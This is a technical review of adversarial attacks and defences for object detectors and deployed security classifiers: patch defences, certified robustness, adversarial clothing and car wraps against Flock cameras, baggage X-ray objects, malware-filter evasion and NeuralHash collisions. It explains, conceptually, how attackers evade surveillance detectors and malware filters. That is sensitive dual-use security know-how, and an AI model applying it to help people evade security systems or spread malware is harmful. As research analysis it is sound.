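The top three averages are within a point of each other, so the lowest scores and running times distinguish the methods better. PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video, while NutNet is among the faster methods. A defence can also lower a detector's score under attack. YOLOv7 scored 65.1 with no defence, 63.7 with NutNet and 56.5 with DIFFender.

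The defence that locates patches most accurately does not necessarily stop the most attacks. NAPGuard's masks matched the true patches best, but NutNet, whose masks were only average, left the fewest successful attacks. A mask that extends beyond the patch does little harm if it covers a wall, but it can hide a person if it covers them. When Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with a phone, PAD often masked people because it mistook them for patches, and several defences that had ranked below it in the digital test did better.

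Naturalistic patches are harder for defences to find but weaker. Two such attacks left undefended detectors with an AP50 of 73 and 71, compared with 34 to 44 for three attacks with conspicuous patterns. SAC, one of six defences compared, barely helped against the naturalistic patches. But the conspicuous patches still did more damage after five of the six defences, including SAC, had run. An attacker therefore gains little from making a patch look natural unless a guard might notice it.

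Defences that learn from examples can fail badly on an unfamiliar patch design. Against the patch from *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, SAC scored only 4.2. After Zheng and colleagues retrained it on APDE patches, which did not include this design, it scored 71.3. The same retraining raised Ad-YOLO's score only from 18.3 to 22.4, so a more varied training set does not always help much.

Zheng and colleagues then adapted the attacks to each defence. SAC was easy to bypass, although Liu and colleagues had reported good results for it against their own adaptive attacks. Patches optimised with a penalty for sharp pixel changes defeated LGS. NutNet, which had performed best in the ordinary test, was more vulnerable than DIFFender. PAD was largely unaffected.

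Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resilience to the difficulty of optimising gradients through Segment Anything, and DIFFender's relative resilience to the randomness in DIFFender. Both are familiar causes of gradient masking, so a better attack might defeat PAD, as happened to k-WTA.

Jedi and Zmask held up for a more convincing reason. An attacker can evade them by lowering the patch's entropy or the strength of the features it produces, but this also makes the patch less effective. However, their scores are low even when the attacker isn't trying to evade them.

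### A median over noisy copies

A certified defence avoids this contest between attack and defence by proving that no attack within a stated limit can succeed on a given image. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) produced the first one for detectors in *Detection as Regression*. Their method, *median smoothing*, runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and takes the median of every box coordinate.

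If a detector runs on nine noisy copies of an image, it might place the left edge of a pedestrian's box at 100, 101, 101, 102, 103, 103, 104, 105 and 240 pixels. The median is 103, but the result at 240 raises the mean to about 118. A small perturbation of the image changes how often each result appears, and this can move the median only to nearby values in the sorted list.

The proof makes this precise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm below ε, the median after the attack must lie between two percentiles of the results on the original image:

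Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25 on the 0–1 pixel scale, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If these are 98 and 109 pixels, no attack within the budget can move the left edge outside that range. In practice, the method estimates the percentiles from 2,000 copies and widens the range slightly to allow for sampling error.

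A box counts as certified if its IoU with the true box stays above 0.5 for every combination of edges within their ranges, and its class label stays the same throughout its range. If each edge of a 100 by 100 pixel box can move by 10 pixels, the worst case is an 80 by 80 box with an IoU of 0.64, which meets the IoU condition. If the edges can move by 15 pixels, the worst IoU is 0.49 and the box fails.

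The method has to match boxes across copies, since a median over a dog's box and a car's box means nothing. Chiang and colleagues group boxes by class and position and sort them within each group. They also run a denoiser before the detector, because noise this strong would otherwise ruin detection. These are the AP50 scores on COCO:

| Detector | Original, clean | Smoothed, clean | Smoothed, certified |
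|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7 | 31.9 | 4.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3 | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5 | 29.9 | 1.5 |

The certified score is very low, and it covers only tiny perturbations. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.36, spread evenly over a 416 by 416 pixel image, changes each value by about 0.13 brightness levels out of 255. DAG broke undefended detectors with changes of only 0.2 to 0.4 levels, which exceed that limit.

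Real robustness at this budget is probably better than 4.2 suggests. When Chiang and colleagues ran DAG for 20 steps against the smoothed detector, recall (the share of objects found) fell by only 1.1%. But the attack computed each gradient by averaging over only five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might reduce recall further. Smoothing also requires 2,000 runs of the detector per image.

### Proving that a patch cannot hide an object

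A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so proofs against patches rely instead on most of the image being untouched. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) applied this idea to object detectors. The system runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where objects are, and raises an alert if the second network finds an object that none of the detector's boxes covers.

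Each feature in the second network depends on only 33 by 33 pixels, with one feature every 8 pixels. A patch 32 pixels wide can therefore affect at most (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 features in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 features for an image of 416 by 416 pixels. The system sets negative evidence for an object to zero, so the patch can at most erase the evidence from those 64 features. An object is certified if enough evidence remains after this erasure for every possible patch position.

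An alert counts as a success in the proof, so an attacker could still disrupt the system by triggering alerts. With YOLOv4, false alerts also occur on 4.0% of clean PASCAL VOC images, which would be 144 an hour at one independent image per second.

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, removed the need for alerts by masking the image itself. ObjectSeeker works as follows:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, black out one side and run the detector, then do the same for the other side. This gives 120 masked images.
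2. Run the detector on the unmasked image as well.
3. Discard any box from a masked image if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the unmasked image, since the two probably show the same object.
4. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap and add them to the output.

If a line across the image misses the patch, the whole patch lies on one side of it. Blacking out that side removes the patch, so what the attacker printed cannot affect the detector's result on that masked image. The defender does not need to know which masks remove the patch, or the patch's size, shape or position.

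An attacker who knows the procedure could still try to get a good box discarded in step 3 by creating a false box in the unmasked image, but the proof covers this case. Suppose a pedestrian's true box has 10,000 pixels, and a masked image without the patch yields a box of 5,000 pixels, 500 of them outside the true box. This second box is discarded only if a false "person" box covers more than 60% of it, or 3,000 pixels. At most 500 of those pixels lie outside the true box, so at least 2,500 lie inside it. Whether or not the good box is discarded, the output therefore includes a "person" box that covers at least a quarter of the true box.

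The certification repeats this check for every patch position. Xiang and colleagues compared both systems using the YOLOR detector and a square patch covering 1% of the image. The table shows the percentage of all objects certified, with the detectors set to find 80% of objects on clean VOC images and 60% on COCO:

| Dataset and patch position | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, far from the object | 32.7 | 58.9 |
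| VOC, close to the object | 25.1 | 46.7 |
| VOC, on the object | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| COCO, far from the object | 13.7 | 41.5 |
| COCO, close to the object | 8.0 | 28.8 |
| COCO, on the object | 3.0 | 15.5 |

Unlike DetectorGuard, ObjectSeeker also certifies the class label. Its clean AP50 was about one point below the ordinary detector's on both datasets. The rates for patches on the object matter most when someone is wearing or holding a patch. In a frame of 640 by 480 pixels, a 1% patch would cover about a tenth of a person whose box is 100 by 300 pixels. Larger patches lower the on-object rates further but barely affect the rates for patches beside the object.

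The guarantee uses a looser standard than the usual one for a correct detection. In these tests, a box counted if it covered any part of the object, and even a box around the whole image would satisfy the definition. The guarantee covers only hiding attacks, so a patch can still make the detector report objects that aren't there.

DetectorGuard takes about twice as long as an ordinary detector, while ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image. These runs are independent, and with eight graphics cards and other optimisations, ObjectSeeker processed 25 VOC images per second. Defending against two patches requires pairs of masks, which multiplies the number of runs. On 200 VOC images with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, ObjectSeeker certified 5.1% of objects with patches on them.

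In Zheng and colleagues' test with one patch on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker had an AP50 of 69.2 and NutNet had 87.4. NutNet's higher score doesn't make it the safer choice against a determined attacker, because the attack wasn't designed to evade it and an adaptive attack can lower the score. ObjectSeeker's certified rate is a minimum that no single-patch attack within the limits can reduce.

### Newer certificates

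Work since 2025 has improved the mathematics of robustness proofs more than it has extended them to ordinary detectors. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) describe certified detection as still at an early stage. They cite a 2025 runway detector by Nirala and Sarkar, a modified YOLOv2 that works on 128-by-128-pixel crops and has a proof of robustness against small changes to every pixel.

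That proof uses *interval bound propagation*, which replaces each pixel with a range and computes the range of every later value. The ranges quickly become too wide because the method treats related terms as unrelated. For example, if x lies between 1 and 1.2, so does 3x − 2x. But the method computes a range from 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 to 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, which is five times as wide. Over many layers, such errors can make the result useless.

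Tighter methods take more computing time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a detection task in which verifiers must prove that at least one box still detects the object. To make this feasible, the task's designers shrank YOLOv2's backbone and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. A common input size of 640 by 640 has about 150 times as many pixels. The time limit averages five minutes per problem.

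Lébé and colleagues use some of the same mathematics without attempting a full proof. They build detectors from layers that cannot enlarge the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, so a small perturbation stays small as it passes through them. On KITTI street scenes, an attack on the class term with an ℓ2 budget of 1 on the 0–1 scale lowered an ordinary FCOS from 78.7 to 35.1 AP50 and their version from 74.7 to 69.0. The final box layers remain unconstrained, so these test results do not guarantee robustness. The method also requires training a new detector without the usual ImageNet weights.

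Research on patch certificates has continued mainly for classifiers. *CertMask* (2025) builds a set of masks that provably covers every position of a patch. It leaves unknown patch sizes to future work, though ObjectSeeker already handles them. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified attack detection to images that the model misclassifies even without a patch.

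ObjectSeeker's certification needs the true bounding boxes, so an operator can learn what share of test objects it covers but not whether it covers the person now in front of the camera. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this gap in the earlier certificates by providing certificates for patched inputs after deployment. A detector would need such a certificate for each object, including any that the patch has hidden.

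## How much of this carries over to security classifiers in use?

Researchers have tested most of the attacks and defences described so far on models they could download and on fixed sets of images. A *deployed security classifier* is a model in real use whose output determines whether a protective action happens. For example, a malware filter blocks a file, and a licence-plate reader alerts the police to a stolen car. The company ZeroEyes runs detectors on security-camera video to flag people carrying guns.

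Some attacks work on security classifiers in use, but usually less reliably than on benchmark models. Malware filters are the clearest case, since researchers have altered malicious programs so that they evaded a commercial product and still worked. The camera tests of August and September 2026 are much weaker evidence because the published accounts include no success rates.

### What surrounds the model

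A white-box attack needs the model's gradients, and operators often don't say which model they use. Berlin's police have installed object-recognition cameras outside the Kottbusser Tor underground station without disclosing the software, according to *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026). An attacker could guess that the cameras run some version of YOLO, as many do, but that might not help much, because TOG perturbations computed on one implementation of YOLOv3 did little damage to another.

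The perturbation also has to reach the model. RAND, a US policy research organisation, considers it unlikely that an attacker could inject noise directly into a remote sensor. If so, that rules out most faint pixel attacks on cameras and leaves printed patterns. With malware filters and image moderation, however, the attacker supplies the digital file. Even then, preprocessing can undo the attack. Resizing the attacked images removed most of AFOG's effect on DETR.

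Many systems combine several models or sensors. The show notes of Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* (2026) stress that person detection and face recognition are different problems. If a camera network searches for faces separately, a shirt that removes the "person" box may leave the face match intact. A second sensor also helps. For example, if a pattern hides a car from a camera on 90% of passes, and an unaffected sensor in the road independently misses 5% of cars, both miss the car on only 4.5% of passes.

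Human review mainly helps against false alerts. In *Big Brother Is Watching*, a podcast interview from the US Army War College's War Room, a speaker describes face-recognition matches as leads that a security officer can discard. But when an attack hides someone, there is no alert to review. The recording still shows the person, but someone needs a reason to watch it.

Finally, operators update their software, whereas an attacker in a benchmark faces the same weights every time. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that without serious testing, nobody has reason to trust clothing sold to defeat face recognition, and that even a tested design might fail against the next software version.

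### A pattern that works in 90% of frames

Laboratory studies usually report how often a pattern works in single images. A surveillance camera may film someone for several seconds, and the operator may need only one detection. Suppose a pattern hides a person in 90% of frames and the person is in view for 30 frames. If each frame is an independent trial, the chance of staying hidden throughout is

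0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. But neighbouring frames look alike, so misses tend to come together. If the 30 frames amount to three groups of ten nearly identical ones, the chance rises to 0.9³, or 73%.

How well the pattern works might also depend on conditions that last for the whole visit, such as the light. Suppose it hides the wearer in 99% of frames on the four visits out of five when the light is good, and in 54% of frames on the rest. The average is still 90%, but the wearer now stays hidden throughout 59% of visits.

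Operators can also require more than one detection before the system raises an alarm. The table compares the two rules for the same average rate of 90%:

| How the misses occur | Hidden if one detection raises an alarm | Hidden if three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 4% | 41% |
| In three groups of ten identical frames | 73% | 73% |
| Depending on the light during the visit | 59% | 80% |

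Requiring three detections removes nearly all random false alarms. If the detector wrongly finds a person in one empty frame out of 1,000, independently each time, 3% of 30-frame clips produce at least one false detection, but only about four in a million produce three. However, if detections of the attacker are also independent between frames, the rule raises the attacker's chance of staying hidden from 4% to 41%.

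An attack's success rate on single images is a poor guide to whether it will hide someone throughout a visit, unless we also know how the detector's misses cluster. Attackers can also optimise for a whole video sequence. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Dingkun Zhou and colleagues (2025) report clothing that conceals its wearer stably as the viewpoint changes, and that also worked when printed and filmed indoors and outdoors.

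Not every camera gets many frames in which to detect an object. Good Morning America (2026) reports that Flock Safety, a US company whose licence-plate readers many police departments use, says its devices do not record continuously. If such a camera took three pictures of a passing car, a pattern that worked in 90% of independent pictures would hide the car in all three 73% of the time.

### The patterned Toyota

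Flock's cameras, the target of the best-known test of 2026, record more than number plates. Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* quotes a company page that also lists make, colour and body type. Schneier's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026) cites a 2024 company presentation that adds decals, bumper stickers and roof racks. Covering the plate would therefore not be enough to hide a car.

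Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, runs noRecognition, a project that designs patterns to hide people and vehicles from detection software. In August he and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of these patterns and drove it past a Flock camera at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. According to Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen said the test had proved the pattern effective, though the wheels had been a challenge. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026) noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

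A fuller account in September described weaker results. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras, If You Turn Your Car Into A Blindfold* (2026), the camera detected the unwrapped Yaris with over 90% confidence. It also detected the car with its body wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view.

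The Yaris experiment had no control car with its body and windows covered in plain vinyl, so we can't tell how much the pattern contributed to the result. Windows are a large part of a car's appearance, and covering them might have defeated the detector whatever the pattern. Wu and colleagues found that even a plain grey patch impaired detection considerably.

The reports also omit the number of passes and give no results for different speeds, distances or light. It would take 29 passes in a row without a detection to show with 95% confidence that the true rate of hiding is above 90%. The reports quote no response from Flock to the test, and they don't establish whether the camera had the same software and settings as the cameras police use.

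Swearingen's broader claims rest on digital tests, 31.7 million of them according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). TechSpot reports that his system has produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. That doesn't show that he tested the products themselves. In the Fast Company article, Swearingen says he has beaten every model individually but is still looking for a single pattern that works across many.

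He also has a commercial interest in the result, since noRecognition sells clothing through a crowdfunding campaign that had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August. He keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera makers can't train on them, but this also prevents anyone else from checking them.

### A shirt in front of a YOLO camera

Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, designed a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes in response to the cameras at Kottbusser Tor. Koebler, a journalist at 404 Media, tried it in front of a camera on which Weckert had installed YOLO. YOLO's "person" box disappeared whenever Koebler held the shirt up and came back when he took it away.

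An outside observer saw this demonstration live, and many real cameras use some version of the model it was run on. It doesn't give a success rate. Koebler also held the shirt in front of his body rather than wearing it, and a plain shirt held in the same place would have hidden part of him too. Weckert does not claim that the shirt works on the police cameras, because he doesn't know what software they run. He plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO, so he evidently doesn't expect the old patterns to keep working.

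Researchers have criticised such limited testing for years. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (December 2020) argues that publishing attacks without representative trials can harm the people who rely on them. Before it was published, advocates had approached several of its authors about using adversarial techniques in high-risk situations. VentureBeat (2020) quotes the paper's finding that clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or how the clothes were worn. A pattern that works on one slim adult standing still may stretch, fold or shrink out of view on someone else.

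An adversarial pattern that fails can also make a person or car easier to identify than if they had no pattern. A guard can easily remember someone in a bright, blurry shirt, and Flock's users can search for cars by their decals. If the detector finds the wrapped Yaris just once, the wrap distinguishes it from every other Yaris in the city.

### Why operators don't simply lower the cut-off

Swearingen says that a Flock camera saves a picture only if it detects a vehicle with at least 75% confidence. An attacker therefore has to lower the confidence from over 90% to below 75%, which is a fairly small change. A detector usually computes its confidence p from a score s, where s = ln(p/(1 − p)). The score is 2.2 at 90% confidence, 1.1 at 75% and −1.1 at 25%. Starting from 90%, the attacker would have to lower the score by 1.1 to reach a 75% cut-off and by 3.3 to reach a 25% cut-off.

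But a lower cut-off also produces more false detections, and a security system can tolerate very few of them. Suppose 10,000 cars pass a plate reader in a day and two are on the police list. The system recognises both but wrongly matches one innocent car in 2,000. It handles 99.95% of innocent cars correctly, yet it produces five false alerts and two true ones, so 71% of its alerts are wrong.

Real systems can have high error rates without any attack. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports a California police analysis that found the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of alerts. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) presents what looks like the same finding as a claim that the cameras read only 29% of all plates correctly. The version limited to alerts is more plausible. Jalopnik also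 mentions a Los Angeles police audit that found 32% of the cars flagged as stolen were false positives.

False alerts have consequences even when people review them. According to an account in The Drive, police tracked a journalist's borrowed Range Rover through Flock cameras for days, then detained him because they believed its plates were stolen. They still believed this after the vehicle's identification number came back clean. An attacker who could cause such alerts on purpose would not also need to fool the officers, at least at first.

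### Traffic signs in commercial cars

A car that reads traffic signs benefits even more from seeing many frames. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign recognition built into commercial cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function, but they did not work generally, and overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

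The researchers identified *spatial memorisation* as a likely reason. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the detection until it has driven past, even if the detector misses the sign in later frames. A pattern that hides a sign only at close range therefore fails if the car has already detected the sign from further away.

The same memory makes it easier to plant a false sign than to hide a real one. Over 30 independent frames again, a pattern that hides a stop sign in 90% of frames hides it in every frame on only 4% of approaches. A fake sign that the detector accepts in only 10% of frames registers at least once on 96% of approaches. A manufacturer can reduce the 96% by requiring several detections in a row, but the system will then recognise real signs later.

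Spatial memorisation would also weaken the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, whose stickers hid the stop sign in only some of the frames. Detecting the sign in a single frame could be enough if it happened early enough for the car to brake.

Lane markings are another target. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) cites a demonstration in which researchers at the Chinese company Tencent made a Tesla Model S change lanes by putting a few stickers on the road. The attack changed how a real product behaved, not just a score. Deployment alone therefore does not protect a vision system, although later software may behave differently.

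### Baggage scanners

An X-ray scanner measures how much radiation passes through a bag. For a single material, the transmitted share is

e^(−μt)

where t is the thickness and μ measures how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. Ink on paper absorbs next to nothing, so a printed patch that fools a camera is practically invisible to a scanner. The attacker has to add a real object, and objects that overlap multiply. If a layer of clothes lets through 50% and a piece of metal 20%, the two together let through 10%.

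Adding an object can only darken the image, so an attacker cannot use the part of an FGSM step that brightens pixels. In the earlier linear example, if half of the weights are positive, darkening alone lowers the score by 1 instead of 2. This limit matters less if the object can change pixel values by much more than 0.02, as metal can.

*X-Adv* (2023) showed that an attack of this kind is possible with real objects. The researchers used the gradients of a surrogate detector to compute the shapes of small metal objects, which they 3D-printed and put into luggage. When they scanned the bags with a commercial X-ray inspection machine, the objects made detectors miss prohibited items.

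The study used a commercial scanner but research detection models, so it does not show that a complete airport system would fail. Screeners also look at the images and can open any bag that contains unexplained metal. Newer scanners that build a three-dimensional image would make it harder for one object to obscure another. The attack therefore threatens a checkpoint most where software alone decides which bags a person examines.

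### Malware filters

Many malware filters use machine learning to decide whether a program is harmful. Aryal and colleagues name Windows Defender, Avast and Cylance as examples. Criminals benefit from evading these filters, and they can often buy or download the product and test files on it.

Even so, DeepFool is of little direct use to them. A filter first converts a program z into a list of numbers, x = φ(z), and then classifies x. DeepFool returns a point x + r just across the decision boundary, but there may be no program whose numbers are x + r. Suppose two of the features record whether the program uses the network and whether it reads the address book, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If both start at 0, a DeepFool step of (0.36, 0.48) gives values that no program can have, and rounding them undoes the step by returning both features to 0.

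Even if an attack treats a file's bytes as pixels, a small change to a byte can alter what the program does. In programs for ordinary PC processors, the byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal". Changing the byte by one, which no one would notice in a photograph, can therefore reverse a decision in the program. Aryal and colleagues describe the general constraint that changes must not affect what the malware does or whether it runs.

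A *problem-space attack* therefore searches over programs instead of feature vectors. It solves

minimise over t in T: f(φ(t(z)))

where f is the filter's score for "malicious" and T is a set of changes known to keep the program working. Gradients can suggest which features to aim for, but each candidate has to be a real file. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, built working Android malware in this way. It evaded both a well-known classifier and a version that its designers had hardened against attack.

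They also described *side-effect features*, which change because the program has to keep working. For example, suppose a file scores 1 point above the cut-off and adding a certain harmless component should lower its score by 0.5. Two such components would be enough, but if each also needs a permission that raises the score by 0.2, each lowers it by only 0.3 and the attacker needs four. The distance DeepFool measures in feature space can therefore be much shorter than the change a real program needs.

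Black-box attacks also work. Aryal and colleagues cite one that used reinforcement learning to alter a few bytes of Windows programs and got past two kinds of classifier based on decision trees, which have no useful gradient. In 2019 the security company Skylight reported that adding text from a video game to malicious files made Cylance's commercial filter accept most of them. The attackers found text that the model weighted too heavily as a sign of a safe file and added plenty of it, without having to find a minimal perturbation.

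Adversarial training can be less effective for security classifiers when its examples don't resemble real attacks. *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared training on arbitrary feature vectors with training on feasible examples, for text, network-traffic and malware classifiers. The arbitrary vectors were as effective as feasible examples in some cases but gave only limited improvement in others, probably because the model learned to resist inputs that no program could produce.

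Generating working malware for every training step is slow, and the model still learns only about the kinds of change in T. An attacker who finds a new kind is in the same position as someone with a new patch design. But a file filter is rarely the only protection. Antivirus products also compare files with lists of known malware, and many watch what a program does as it runs. Changing unused bytes does not affect that behaviour.

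### Image moderation on the user's own phone

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check iPhone photos for known images of child abuse before they were uploaded to its servers. The system relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that turns a photo into a short code, so that slightly altered copies of the same picture get the same code. A version of the network was already in the iPhone's software. Developers extracted it that month, and others soon published pairs of unrelated images with identical codes.

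Extracting the network turned a black-box problem into a white-box one. Any model that runs on the user's device carries this risk, which a model on the operator's server avoids. The attack also produced false matches, which could direct suspicion at an innocent person. The same access helps someone alter a prohibited image until its code changes.

Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one. Its design also required about 30 matches before anything happened, followed by a check with a different, secret network and a review by a person. These steps are a good defence against false matches, since an image would have to fool both networks. They don't help catch a prohibited image that the first network fails to match. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022 without putting it into use, so no one knows how well the whole system would have worked.

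### What attackers actually do

In their 2022 paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues include a case study of a commercial phishing detector that uses images of web pages to recognise fake login pages that imitate a company's own. Among pages that had caused the detector trouble, they found simple tricks such as blurring, cropping or masking the company's logo. The altered pages still had to convince a hurried person, but attackers could make them without access to the model or a surrogate, and without a budget ε.

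Opponents of Flock's cameras also have simpler methods than adversarial patterns. OPB reports that people have stolen, sawn down, painted over or shot at the cameras in at least 36 states. Paint works on every camera model and software version, and the person using it can see that it has worked, but the operator notices the damage.

That difference also biases the evidence. A sawn-off pole ends up in a police report, but a car that the detector misses triggers no alert and probably leaves no record, so incident counts will overrepresent crude attacks relative to successful hidden ones. The phishing study is better evidence on this point because its researchers examined pages that a real detector had trouble classifying, rather than relying on reported attacks.

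Criminals may also change their methods. Computing a patch used to require some expertise, but software and trained surrogates are now easy to download, and someone who buys patterned clothing needs no expertise. Gradient attacks become more attractive when the target is valuable, the attacker can test in private and cruder methods would be noticed. Evading malware detection meets all three conditions, but a burglar has much less reason to use a gradient attack because he can simply wear a hood.

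### What the known defences offer an operator

A car wrapped in an adversarial pattern violates the assumptions of most patch defences. ObjectSeeker's proof depends on masks that remove the whole patch and leave part of the object visible, which is impossible if the pattern covers the entire car. A defence that paints over suspicious regions might remove the car along with the pattern. The operator could instead treat the pattern as a reason for an alert, as Ad-YOLO does, but such a system might miss new designs and raise false alarms for vans with bright advertising.

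ObjectSeeker seems better suited to baggage screening. A small metal object occupies one region of the image, and a scanner has seconds for each bag, which is enough time to run the detector 121 times. The proof would not apply if the object lay directly over a prohibited item and left too little of it visible. Detectors would also have to recognise items in half-masked X-ray images, which the tests on ordinary photographs don't cover.

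Camera makers can retrain their detectors on patterns they find in use, and will probably try this defence first. An attacker could then compute a new pattern against the updated detector, as in Bayer and colleagues' experiment. The attacker would need access to the new model or a good surrogate and would have to print the clothing again, while the operator can update thousands of cameras at once.

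The table rates how far each result carries over to deployed systems. "Shown" means that someone has demonstrated it on a deployed product or a close equivalent. "Plausible" means that the mechanism should work but no one has tested it on such a system. "Doubtful" means that existing evidence points against the result carrying over, or that the result depends on conditions that rarely hold.

| Attack or defence | Carries over? | Main reason |
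|---|---|---|
| Faint pixel changes to a live camera image | Doubtful | The attacker must get into the image stream |
| Faint pixel changes to uploaded images | Plausible; false matches shown for NeuralHash | The attacker controls the file, but the model is often secret |
| DeepFool as an attack on malware filters | Doubtful | Its steps do not correspond to working programs |
| Problem-space changes to malware | Shown | Altered files got past Cylance's product |
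| Patterned clothing against a known YOLO model | Shown in a live demonstration | Koebler saw the box vanish; no success rate |
| Patterned clothing against undisclosed police cameras | Untested | Weckert does not know the software |
| Patterned wrap on a car's body against Flock | Doubtful | Carscoops reports that the camera still detected the car |
| Wrap that also covers the windows | Shown once | No plain wrap for comparison |
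| Patterns on traffic signs | Shown for some functions, doubtful in general | Cars remember signs they have already detected |
| Computed metal objects in baggage | Plausible | Real scanner, but research detectors |
| Attacks that slow the detector down | Untested | The effect depends on the hardware and on NMS |
| Adversarial training of camera detectors | Plausible | Protects research models, at a cost in clean accuracy |
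| Adversarial training of malware filters | Plausible | Depends on how realistic the training examples are |
| Smoother activation functions | Untested | They help mainly in combination with adversarial training |
| Image cleaning | Doubtful | Little benefit for detectors even in easy tests |
| Finding and covering patches | Plausible for small patches, doubtful for full wraps | Adaptive attacks defeat several methods |
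| Certified masking | Plausible for baggage, doubtful for full wraps | The proof needs part of the object to stay visible |
| Several frames or a second sensor | Shown for traffic signs, plausible elsewhere | Helps most when the misses are independent |
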